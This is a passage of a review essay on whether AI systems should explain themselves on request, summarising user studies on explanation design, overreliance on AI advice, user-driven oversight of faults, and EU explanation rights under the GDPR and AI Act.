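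Twelve people each acted out three to six scenarios around a university campus, thinking aloud as they used the explanations on a tablet. In one scenario, the participant was looking for a book in the library when a colleague called and the phone rang loudly. Laksa had reported to the colleague that the participant was available because it had misidentified the library as a nearby office.

The questions people asked depended on what they were trying to do. They tried everything when they were only exploring, but when they were deciding whether to call a friend, they mostly looked at the information Laksa had used and made up a story to fit it. One man learned that his friend's phone was lying flat and guessed that the friend was asleep or eating. Most people stopped there unless something looked wrong. They used explanations most when Laksa behaved unexpectedly, which also fits the view that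 people ask when an output surprises them.

People who expected a different conclusion often wanted to know why Laksa had not reached it. The "why not" explanation identified the condition responsible, but many participants instead asked when Laksa *would* reach the conclusion they expected, and then compared the conditions with the current situation themselves. One woman who did this in the library had to check three conditions. She saw "library" among them and wrongly thought that Laksa had identified her location.

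One participant said the long menu had too many questions to choose from, and several complained about the number of reasons, which could reach nine for a single conclusion. One wanted three or four at most. Many found the diagrams of the phone's motion too technical. People liked the certainty rating because it was a single number, but a short answer can mislead. One man accepted that a friend was listening to music because Laksa rated that conclusion 93% certain, when the friend was in a meeting. Lim and Dey recommend showing the conclusion and its certainty first, then offering only one to three questions at a time.

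The researchers asked participants to investigate each incident, so the study can't show how often people would open such a menu on their own phones. But it does suggest that someone might give up on the menu after asking "why?" and learning nothing about the answer they expected.

A clear explanation may not benefit the company that provides it, either. When people learned that poor location sensing had caused the interruption in the library, three forgave Laksa because the task was hard, but two judged it more harshly than before. A company that expects harsher judgment has a reason to hide its explanations.

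### Too long or too thin

*How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025) reports that users of everyday software say they prefer moderately detailed explanations in short text, and that this preference has no clear relationship with how well they know the app.

The explanations people prefer in a survey may not be the ones that serve them best in use. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways of shortening an explanation. A designer can make it less *complete*, by leaving out parts of how the system works, or less *sound*, by describing the system in a way that isn't quite true.

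Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. The recommender found listeners with similar tastes and then used 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on features such as tempo and loudness, to predict whether the participant would like a song. The soundest explanation showed a sample of these trees. The least sound one showed a single feature, such as loudness, as if it alone had determined the prediction. They compare this to a film service that explains a suggestion by its genre.

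| Explanation | Account of why the recommender chose the song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium on both | One simpler tree | 10 | No |
| Sound but incomplete | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No |
| Complete but oversimplified | One feature | 15 | Yes |

The researchers expected the medium version to work best, but most people who received it were among those who understood the recommender least. Three of the four highest scores came from people who received the sound and complete version.

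Oversimplified explanations damaged trust. The three lowest trust ratings all came from people who saw one feature per song, one of whom said of loudness, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that". People who saw one feature also looked at the song explanation for fewer songs, 6.3 on average compared with 7.6 for people who saw the real trees, and went back to earlier explanations less often. Kulesza and colleagues warn that people may ignore explanations they distrust. But the real trees were harder to follow. People who saw them expressed questions or uncertainty about twice as often as the others, so they may have done some of their extra reading because they were struggling to understand.

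The same oversimplified version did best when participants weighed the benefits of the explanations against the effort, scoring more than three times as high as either the medium version or the sound but incomplete one. It included the overview and the full list of similar listeners, which may have made up for its crude account of each song. Kulesza and colleagues therefore advise designers whose users won't read a full explanation to simplify its parts before removing any. This advice is risky because it leads towards the version that participants trusted least. Each version also had only four or five readers, so one unusual person could have changed the ranking.

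### Four labels on a watch

Designers have to choose between brevity and detail on a very small screen. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) showed 44 people short first-person videos and asked them to imagine being the person wearing the watch. After each video, a simulated smartwatch on a computer screen recommended an action, such as opening a playlist for running, and the participant accepted or dismissed it.

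Each person saw ten recommendations without an explanation and ten with each of three kinds of explanation. The first kind was a scrollable paragraph. The second always showed four short labels with icons, which gave the AI's guesses about the person's goal, their activity, their location and the object they were using. The third, adaptive kind showed these labels automatically for the half of the recommendations where the AI's confidence was low, and hid them behind a button for the rest.

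| Compared with no explanation | Extra time to decide | Change in recommendations accepted | Change in satisfaction with recommendations (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 4.6 seconds | -0.4 points | +0.5 |
| Labels always visible | 1.9 seconds | +6.8 points | +0.7 |
| Adaptive labels | 2.7 seconds | +0.9 points | +0.3 |

People took about 0.8 seconds longer with the adaptive version, which hid the labels half of the time, than when the labels were always visible. This may be because they had to decide whether to press the button, or the difference may be chance. The difference in satisfaction between these two versions was significant. Compared with no explanation, the other two versions significantly raised both trust and satisfaction, but the adaptive version raised neither significantly.

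In interviews, 30 of the 44 participants disliked the extra effort of the adaptive version, and one called the button "an unnecessary step". Yet 28 wanted more control over how much explanation they saw, which a button provides. Thirty found the paragraph too long, but 31 found it easy to understand because it sounded like a person talking. Twenty-three had trouble working out what the icons meant or how they fitted together. People were about half a point less satisfied with the labels as explanations than with the paragraph, though the difference was not quite statistically significant for the labels that were always visible.

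The higher acceptance rate isn't necessarily an improvement. The AI had little confidence in half of the recommendations, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the icons may have made recommendations look trustworthy before people had thought about them.

### From opening to reading

Better design seems to get users to open explanations more reliably than it keeps them reading. When the tutoring program first opened an explanation automatically, 19 of the 20 students looked at the page for at least five seconds. Over the first three showings, viewing times mostly ranged from about 40 seconds down to 5. From the fourth to the sixth, they ranged from 5 seconds down to 0.8.

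Some of this decline is harmless, because parts of the page were the same for every hint and a returning reader needs less time. Four of the seven students who dismissed the prompt to stay had already spent more than 27 seconds on an earlier explanation. But a student who glances at a page for 0.8 seconds is unlikely to learn why a new hint appeared. Six students found the explanations or hints confusing or distracting. Two of them thought the explanations were too wordy, two thought the hints were unimportant, and two thought the windows appeared too often. Bahel and colleagues suggest that the program could track each student's attention and, once it falls, go back to offering explanations through a button, though most of the comparison group never pressed that button.

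*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) studied a tool for checking whether algorithms are fair, and found that how often people clicked or hovered over explanations did not correlate with how well they understood the tool. Curious and confused people both opened many explanations, and the logs did not show which people were curious and which were confused.

A study of software developers comes closer to a work setting. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the redesign of a tool that explains security warnings in code. Users of a prototype found the explanations too long, and people at a later workshop thought a shortened version still had too much text. The redesigned explanations therefore began with a one-sentence summary and short sections on what was wrong, why it mattered, where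 it was and how to fix it. Developers could also open an explanation of each step by which unsafe data moved through the program, or a "deep dive" with expert detail.

Usage logs from 16 people working with the new version show that 12 opened explanations of individual steps, 134 times in all, but only six opened the deep dive, 12 times in all. Both took a click, so having to ask does not explain why fewer people opened the deep dive. The step explanations were short and answered a specific question about a specific line of code, as proponents of this view recommend. Johnson and colleagues regard the low use of the deep dive as a success, because the summary had usually been enough. That may be right, but a badly designed deep dive could have produced the same count, so it is hard to judge from clicks alone how well an explanation was offered.

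The 24 participants in the experiment rated the new version easier to use than the old one (85.0 against 77.3 out of 100). They also proposed correct fixes for 41% of the real vulnerabilities they examined, compared with 19% when using the old version, though this difference could be due to chance. Their trust in the tool's assessments hardly changed, and there was no clear change in their speed or in how accurately they told real vulnerabilities from false alarms. Most had time for only two or three warnings with each version, so the experiment could detect only a large improvement in accuracy.

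Experiments like these probably make a new design look more effective than it would be in everyday use. Wang and colleagues caution that the laboratory setting may have made people more curious than they would be in daily life. The developers had 15 minutes to review five warnings and no other work to do. At the workshop, practitioners described scans that produce hundreds of warnings, and the most experienced of those surveyed said that people often lack the motivation to start on a list of a thousand.

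## Whether reading more explanations would improve decisions

Better design can get more people to open an explanation, but an unopened explanation is a loss only if reading it would have led to a better decision. The tutoring students learned more when the first page opened automatically, but the tests didn't measure whether they could tell a good hint from a bad one. In experiments on decisions, however, people skim many of the explanations they are shown, and those who absorb them often agree with the AI more, even when it is wrong.

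### Shown but barely read

In the experiments behind *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice based on facts such as the student's grades, credits and debts, then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. In most versions, the suggestion came with an explanation of which facts had counted most. In one round, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction.

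The researchers concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well. They had first thought that almost nobody took the task seriously, but then found that quick decisions were no less accurate than slow ones. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. The instruction also appeared in the easiest of the 15 cases, where every participant's first choice was right and the AI agreed with it. The 87% is therefore a poor guide to what people do when a case is hard or the AI contradicts them. A participant who read the instruction but took it for a mistake could also have failed the test.

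The viewing times are more informative because they cover all the cases. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases, and they took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. The accuracy of quick decisions doesn't show that reading was useless, since people probably spent longest on the hardest cases.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Text explanations took the longest to consider and were the most likely to change people's minds. But participants with no experience of AI who saw text explanations switched about as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). These subgroups were small, and the researchers compared them without a statistical test. Over the whole experiment,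 participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their own to 72.3% with the AI, compared with the roughly 73% they would have scored by copying the AI every time.

### Reasoning and extra knowledge

People can contribute most when they know something the AI doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. For each of 40 candidates, participants decided whether to hire, saw a language model's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

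For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told them that the model did not have this rating. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Two other groups watched its reasoning appear word by word, one in a brief version with one line of argument and the other in a longer version with three.

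Once participants had the extra rating, they agreed with 77.3% of the recommendations if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw the brief reasoning and 81.7% if they saw the longer version. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for participants who saw no reasoning, but only 16.2 for those who saw the brief version and 15.0 for those who saw the longer one.

Part of that difference may not be a loss. According to Chen and colleagues, seeing the reasoning slightly improved decisions about the first 20 candidates, when the model's judgments were better than people's, and this left those groups less room to improve. The reasoning could also have been useful later. If it showed that a candidate was borderline on education and experience, people should have decided based on personality. On average, though, people who saw the reasoning just agreed with the model more.

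The hiring task was artificial, and an experienced manager might have more confidence in a personal impression of a candidate than the participants did. Participants were also shown the reasoning, whereas many chatbots hide it behind a control, and people who choose to open it may read more critically. But even a critical reader can't count on a reasoning trace to show how the model reached its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that these traces do not faithfully represent a model's computations.

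### Right and wrong medical advice

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of explanations separately when an AI was right and when it was wrong. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 257 medical students each worked through 15 cases. For each case, they divided 100 points among five medicines according to how likely each was to be correct, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Half of the students also saw the AI's medical reasoning. The AI was right in 73.4% of cases, and the students had scored 61.7% on a preliminary test.

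The table shows the average share of points that students gave to the correct medicine after seeing the advice.

| Case | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| AI right, student wrong at first | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| AI wrong, student right at first | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Explanations did the most harm to students who had started with the right medicine. When the AI was wrong, these students gave the right medicine 14.4 fewer points if they saw an explanation. They had little to gain when the AI was right, since they already gave the right medicine about 96 points without an explanation.

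Explanations improve average accuracy if

*a* × *g* > (1 − *a*) × *h*,

where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *g* is the gain when the AI is right and *h* is the loss when it is wrong. With a gain of 6.3 points and a loss of 4.9, explanations help as long as the AI is right more than 44% of the time. At the AI's actual accuracy, they added 3.3 points. For students who were right at first, however, the gain was only 0.6 points and the loss 14.4, so the AI would have to be right in 96% of such cases before explanations helped. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier version of the paper, the overall gain and loss were 4.3 and 4.6 points, which would reduce the net benefit to about 1.9.

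The net benefit could have come from students deferring more to an AI that was more accurate than they were, rather than from judging its advice better. Those who saw explanations gave the correct medicine about 71 points on average, while someone who gave all 100 points to the AI's first choice every time would have averaged 73.4. The decision rule for asking assumes that an explanation sometimes reveals an error and otherwise only wastes time, but in this experiment explanations concealed more errors than they revealed.

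Explanations are also less certain to help when the AI is right than to hurt when it is wrong. In a randomized trial with 111 medical students, misleading explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly improve it (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

#### Would a probability help?

Half of Khanna's students saw a single recommendation, and the others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, students did 6.6 points worse with explanations if they saw the probabilities, and 3.1 points worse if they saw the single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities made explanations more harmful, because a persuasive explanation can turn stated uncertainty into false confidence. But this difference could be due to chance.

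Seeing the probabilities seems to have helped students when the AI was wrong. Without explanations, students who saw probabilities gave the correct medicine 18.2 points, and those who saw a single recommendation gave it 10.4. With explanations, the figures were 11.6 and 7.3. Students who saw only the probabilities therefore resisted wrong advice best, but they also followed right advice slightly less.

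SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a similar result from Ruth Cohen and colleagues. People caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The researchers revised their paper in August 2026 and reported that the differences in error-catching among their four kinds of support were not quite statistically significant (p = .055). They also dropped their earlier claim of a "persuasion paradox" and concluded that no single kind of support works for every task.

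### Screening proposals for innovations

Medical questions have right answers, but much professional work depends on judgement. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to accept or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with the model's written reasons.

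Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. This figure covers everyone who had AI, so it doesn't measure the effect of the explanations alone. Adding written reasons made evaluators follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions. How persuasive and consistent the reasons were across the judging criteria predicted whether people followed them.

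A revised version of the study strengthened the case against explanations. According to the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI did better than the group without it. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the newer version, plain recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. Evaluators who were given reasons rejected more proposals wrongly and overruled the AI less often when it was mistaken. The researchers suggest that these evaluators read the AI's text instead of checking the proposals themselves.

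"Wrongly" here means that an independent panel of experts would have let the proposal through. Nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded, and the panel could have missed good ideas too. Still, both versions report that the reasons brought no improvement over a bare recommendation and took extra time to read.

### Details, links and contradictions

A chatbot usually gives some explanation without being asked, by adding supporting details to its answer. These details support the answer but may not reflect how the model produced it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared supporting details with links to sources. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, with answers from an invented chatbot that was right half the time. Each answer came with supporting details, three links, both or neither.

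| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Supporting details | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more than right ones. Supporting details raised agreement with both. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what someone designing for oversight would want.

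However, supporting details alone would lead to more correct decisions than links alone if the chatbot were right more than about 75% of the time and people still responded to it in the same way. This is because the details would lead people to accept its answers, which would also make its remaining errors harder to catch.

Supporting details also made people less likely to want to ask more. After a wrong answer, participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask in 65.3% of cases when the answer came without details or links, but in only 27.6% when it came with supporting details. A chatbot that explains its answers unasked may therefore receive fewer questions without giving users any better reason to believe those answers.

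Most participants (189 of the 308) never clicked a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The researchers had found the linked pages to be real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users of an actual chatbot can't assume. Some participants trusted an answer more just because it had links, which could mislead them if the links were bad.

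Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which puts the share at about half. Participants could have used these explanations to reject the answers, but they still agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

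### Thinking before seeing the advice

People may overlook such errors because they start from the AI's answer and read the explanation as support for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that give people time to think first. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise the ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

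Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In three other designs, participants had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, make their own decision before seeing it, or press a button to reveal it. Some participants had no AI.

| Finding the main source of carbohydrate | No AI | Advice shown at once | Three designs that delayed advice |
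|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The fall in overreliance from 64% to 48% is the combined result for all three designs that delayed advice, so it doesn't estimate the effect of the button alone. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, but the groups were too small to show that the designs worked equally well.

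The button hid the advice as well as the explanation. Participants who never pressed it worked without AI, and people without AI did best on the meals that the AI got wrong. An ordinary "why?" button hides only the explanation, so users who ignore it can still follow the advice. This experiment therefore provides no evidence that putting only the explanation behind a button reduces overreliance.

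Delaying the advice did not improve results across all the meals combined. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the main source about 72% of the time with immediate advice but only about 67% with delayed advice. This loss nearly cancelled the gain on the meals that the AI got wrong. The 16-point fall in overreliance applies only to finding the ingredient to remove. For the whole answer, including the replacement, people followed wrong suggestions 30% of the time with immediate advice and 26% with delayed advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

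The delay reduced overreliance most among people with a high need for cognition, from 77% to 57%. Among people with a low need for cognition, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. This second group overrelied less to begin with, partly because they made more mistakes of their own. On the meals that the AI got wrong, participants in general did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose a design by user ratings might reject the one that helped users catch the most errors.

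### Explanations that expose errors

Explanations are most worth reading when they make errors easier to detect. A reader could refute the answer about Brazil by comparing two numbers, and a wrong path in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes visibly crossed a wall. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues more generally that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, and that their value lies in letting the person verify the output. By this standard, a fluent paragraph about why a medicine suits a patient is of little use to a student who doesn't already know which medicine is right.

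Even an accurate explanation can make an error harder to spot. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested AI advice on chest X-rays and varied the correctness of the advice and the explanation separately. Correct explanations improved people's decisions when the advice was also correct, but misled people into agreeing with the advice when it was wrong. For example, an AI could accurately describe a shadow on the lung but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A reader who checks the description and finds nothing wrong may trust the conclusion more.

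The reader also has to recognise an error once the explanation exposes it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a biased AI model reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The explanations highlighted the irrelevant features the model relied on, such as low bone density, but did not help the clinicians regain the lost accuracy. They may not have realised that the highlighted areas were a reason to reject the model's diagnosis.

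The benefit of explanations can depend on the reader's experience. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave members of the public and primary care physicians AI assistance in diagnosing skin conditions. Explanations from a language model made the public more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, while experienced physicians benefited in both cases. However, when the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before thinking about the case themselves.

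An explanation that makes errors easy to spot helps only if people check it. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Whenever the AI was wrong, the main source of carbohydrate was missing from the list. Participants could have found the error by comparing the list with the photograph, but when the advice appeared immediately, they found the right ingredient in only 8% of those meals.

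## Oversight that depends on users asking

Explanations on request let users check outputs they doubt. This works as a safeguard only if a user asks about a wrong output, recognises the fault from the explanation, and reports it to someone who can fix the system.

### From a wrong output to a report

Suppose users ask about 15% of wrong outputs, half of those who ask recognise the fault, and a fifth of those who recognise it report it. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the losses add up. The chance that one wrong output leads to a report is

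0.15 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

If *n* users meet the same fault independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − (1 − 0.015)^*n*, or 78% for 100 users. A report becomes more likely than not at 46 users and 95% likely at 199. A fault that occurs only once, such as a wrong dose for one patient, goes unreported 98.5% of the time.

An asking rate of 15% is close to the share of Claude conversations in which users questioned the model's reasoning, but it is probably too high for single answers. The rough estimate for single answers is 3.4%, and at that rate the chance that at least one of 100 users would report the fault is only 29%.

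By comparison, reviewers might audit a random 5% of outputs, recognise half of the faults in them and report all they find. This audit would catch a given wrong output 2.5% of the time, and would have a 92% chance of catching, at least once, a fault that appears in 100 outputs. Users look at three times as many outputs as the reviewers, but most of the faults they recognise never reach the company.

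Users would match the audit if a third of those who recognised a fault reported it, instead of a fifth. To get the same result from more requests alone, the company would have to raise the asking rate from 15% to 25%. A "report this" button beside the explanation may therefore be an easier improvement than a more prominent "why?" button.

People may also have reasons to stay silent that a button can't remove. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found that contract clauses people hadn't read when they signed still had a harmful psychological effect once they discovered a deception. An unopened explanation might have a similar effect if users blame themselves for not opening it, though the studies concerned contracts, not software.

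A user who recognises a fault can ignore the output without telling anyone. In the example, this protects the person who asked in 7.5% of cases, but the company learns nothing and the next user gets the same wrong answer.

Oversight by users also takes time. If people ask about 15% of a million outputs and spend 20 seconds on each explanation, that adds up to 833 hours. Reviewers who take two minutes per output would need 1,667 hours for the 5% audit. The company pays for the reviewers' time but not for the users', which makes relying on users seem to take less time than it does.

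### When users are not independent

The 78% figure assumes that each of the 100 users has a separate chance of catching the fault, but often they will all miss it for the same reason. If everyone who opens the explanation can see the same half of the faults and nobody can see the other half, the average recognition rate is still 50%. But the chance that at least one of 100 users reports a randomly chosen fault is then only 48%, and adding users cannot raise it above 50%. Plausible errors have this effect because they arouse no suspicion, and so do explanations that make wrong advice more convincing. Reviewers can miss the same faults unless they check outputs against something other than the system's own explanation.

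The same people may do all the asking. If 15% of people always ask and the rest never do, the result for 100 randomly chosen users doesn't change. But if one doctor at a small clinic encounters the fault 100 times, the chance of a report is only about 15%, because it depends almost entirely on whether that doctor is someone who asks. Repeated exposure is therefore much less likely to lead to a report of a fault in a specialised tool with few users than in a popular one.

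Some faults mainly affect people who seldom ask for explanations. A benefits system might misread the records of applicants with irregular work, who might have little time to question it. If they ask about 2% of wrong outputs, the chance that at least one of 100 affected applicants will report the fault is only 18%.

Having many users can even make each one less likely to report a fault, if they all assume somebody else already has. And a company that receives thousands of complaints may not investigate a fault that only one person reports. If it acts only after three reports of the same fault, a fault that 100 users encounter has a 19% chance of prompting action.

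### Can a few who ask protect the rest?

Someone who favours relying on users to request explanations can accept that most never will. A few careful users may be enough if everyone gets the same system, because the company has to satisfy them and can't tell them apart from the others.

Legal scholars have long made this argument about the standard contracts that nearly everyone accepts without reading. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, call it the "informed minority" hypothesis and credit its best-known version to Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde (1979). Some buyers read the terms and refuse to buy if the terms are bad. A seller that can't tell them from other buyers has to offer everyone the same contract. In a competitive market with enough readers, the seller loses more by driving them away than it gains by exploiting those who don't read. In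 one numerical example from Schwartz and Wilde, a third of buyers were enough to produce a competitive price.

Bakos and colleagues tested whether software buyers included such a minority. In the version published in 2014, they followed the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for retail software opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. Comparing sellers online took so little effort that getting to the agreement can't have been the main obstacle. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle was reading and understanding it.

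The 2009 version made generous assumptions about buyers. It counted anyone who stayed on the agreement for more than a second as a reader, and it assumed that every reader would refuse to buy if the seller left out one favourable term, maintenance and support. Even then, a seller would lose less by losing all its readers than by offering that term. Bakos and colleagues thought this would probably hold even if readers were ten to a hundred times as common. A hundred times 0.2% is 20%, so even if 15% of users asked for explanations, a company might not lose enough sales to make it change its behaviour.

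The few readers tended to be older and to have higher incomes than typical buyers. People were more likely to open the agreements of small companies or of suspicious-looking products such as free software. This may be a sensible use of attention, but it leaves large, familiar companies mostly unchecked. Bakos and colleagues acknowledge that this could be harmless if such companies offer fair terms to protect their reputations.

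The defenders' argument is stronger for explanations than for contracts, because a user who finds a fault can publish it, and one convincing report may be enough to protect others. Contract readers protect others by taking their money elsewhere, which has little effect unless many do it. If people opened explanations as rarely as software licences, at 0.2%, and the other two rates in the example stayed the same, a fault met by 100 people would lead to a report about 2% of the time, but one met by a million would lead to about 200 reports.

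Another difference, which favours the critics, is that every buyer gets the same contract, so one reader can tell everyone what is in it. An explanation of why a program refused one person's loan reveals little about anyone else's. If the program approves men slightly more often than similar women, each refused woman may get an accurate explanation that mentions only her income and debts. Finding the pattern requires comparing many decisions, which no individual request allows.

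The minority of users who ask for explanations can protect the rest when a system is widely used, the fault repeats, and a single explanation is enough to expose it. An individual decision by a hospital or an employer may meet none of these conditions.

### Keeping an explanation ready

Offering explanations could improve a system even if no user asked for one, because the company would have to be ready to give them. To say why a program refused a customer, a company needs to know what data the program used and how. It may find errors while working this out, or choose a simpler model because it can't explain the complicated one. MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging command, so the ability to explain had helped its programmers before any physician typed WHY.

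Eiband, Schneider and Buschek (2018), in *Normative vs Pragmatic*, describe two views that differ on whether it is enough to make explanations available. On the normative view, people have a right to an explanation, and the option of getting one can be enough even if few use it. The strictest version of this view would forbid any decision that seriously affects people unless they can understand and contest it. On the pragmatic view, explanations exist to help people use a system well, and the option alone achieves little because very few users will take it up, so designers should put small explanations into the normal course of work.

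Preparation is more likely to discipline a company if being caught without a good explanation is expensive. For example, proper explanations might cost a company €50,000 a year, and losing a court case over a bad one might cost €1 million. If one affected person in 100,000 sues and wins, a company that makes 10,000 decisions a year has about a 10% chance of losing a case that year. Its expected loss is about €95,000, so preparing is worthwhile. A company that makes 1,000 decisions a year has an expected loss of about €10,000 and would save money on average by not preparing.

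The threat fades if nobody ever tests the explanations. A company can then satisfy the rule with a vague paragraph, and even an honest explanation can become outdated when the model changes. An unused option may also reassure people without good reason. Eiband and colleagues suggest that the presence of an explanation can create "background trust". If users trust a system because somebody could check it, and each assumes that somebody has, the option increases their trust even when nobody has checked.

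### Laws that rest on a request

Several laws give the right to an explanation to the person a decision affects, such as a refused borrower, rather than to the employee who uses the system. The affected person is better placed to ask. A refusal gives the borrower a reason to want an explanation, they may recognise wrong information about their own life, and they have no bonus that depends on accepting the program's advice. But people who benefit from an error have no reason to ask about it, and job applicants who never learn that a program rejected them may not know to ask.

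#### A €10 phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. A dispute in Austria tested what this means. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that her credit score was good and she took the matter to the data protection authority.

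An Austrian court ruled in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving a woman meaningful information, or at least a sufficient reason why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce the decision then asked the EU's highest court what the company had to do in practice.

The EU court ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the "why not" answer that Laksa's users often wanted. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.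 National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

The case supports the idea that one person who asks can protect others, since the ruling binds other national courts facing a similar issue. It also supports the argument about preparation, because a company can't describe the procedure it actually applied unless it has kept track of it. But the contract was worth €120 a year, and the customer needed a further ruling even after winning a final judgment. Few people would go to court repeatedly over a phone contract, so a right that depends on such people may go unenforced for years.

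#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation. The right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes many systems for hiring, education and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

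Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, but not Article 86. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates.

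The practical effect of Article 86 in December 2026 is much less certain. The provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is among the postponed rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for those rules. A company could argue that until then it has no "high-risk" system to explain. Someone who wants an explanation could reply that legislators left Article 86 unchanged and must have meant it to have some effect.

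Another amended provision may limit the right for longer. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems on the market before the new date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Read literally, this could exempt a bank from Article 86 if it keeps using the same credit model, though the GDPR might still require an explanation. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.

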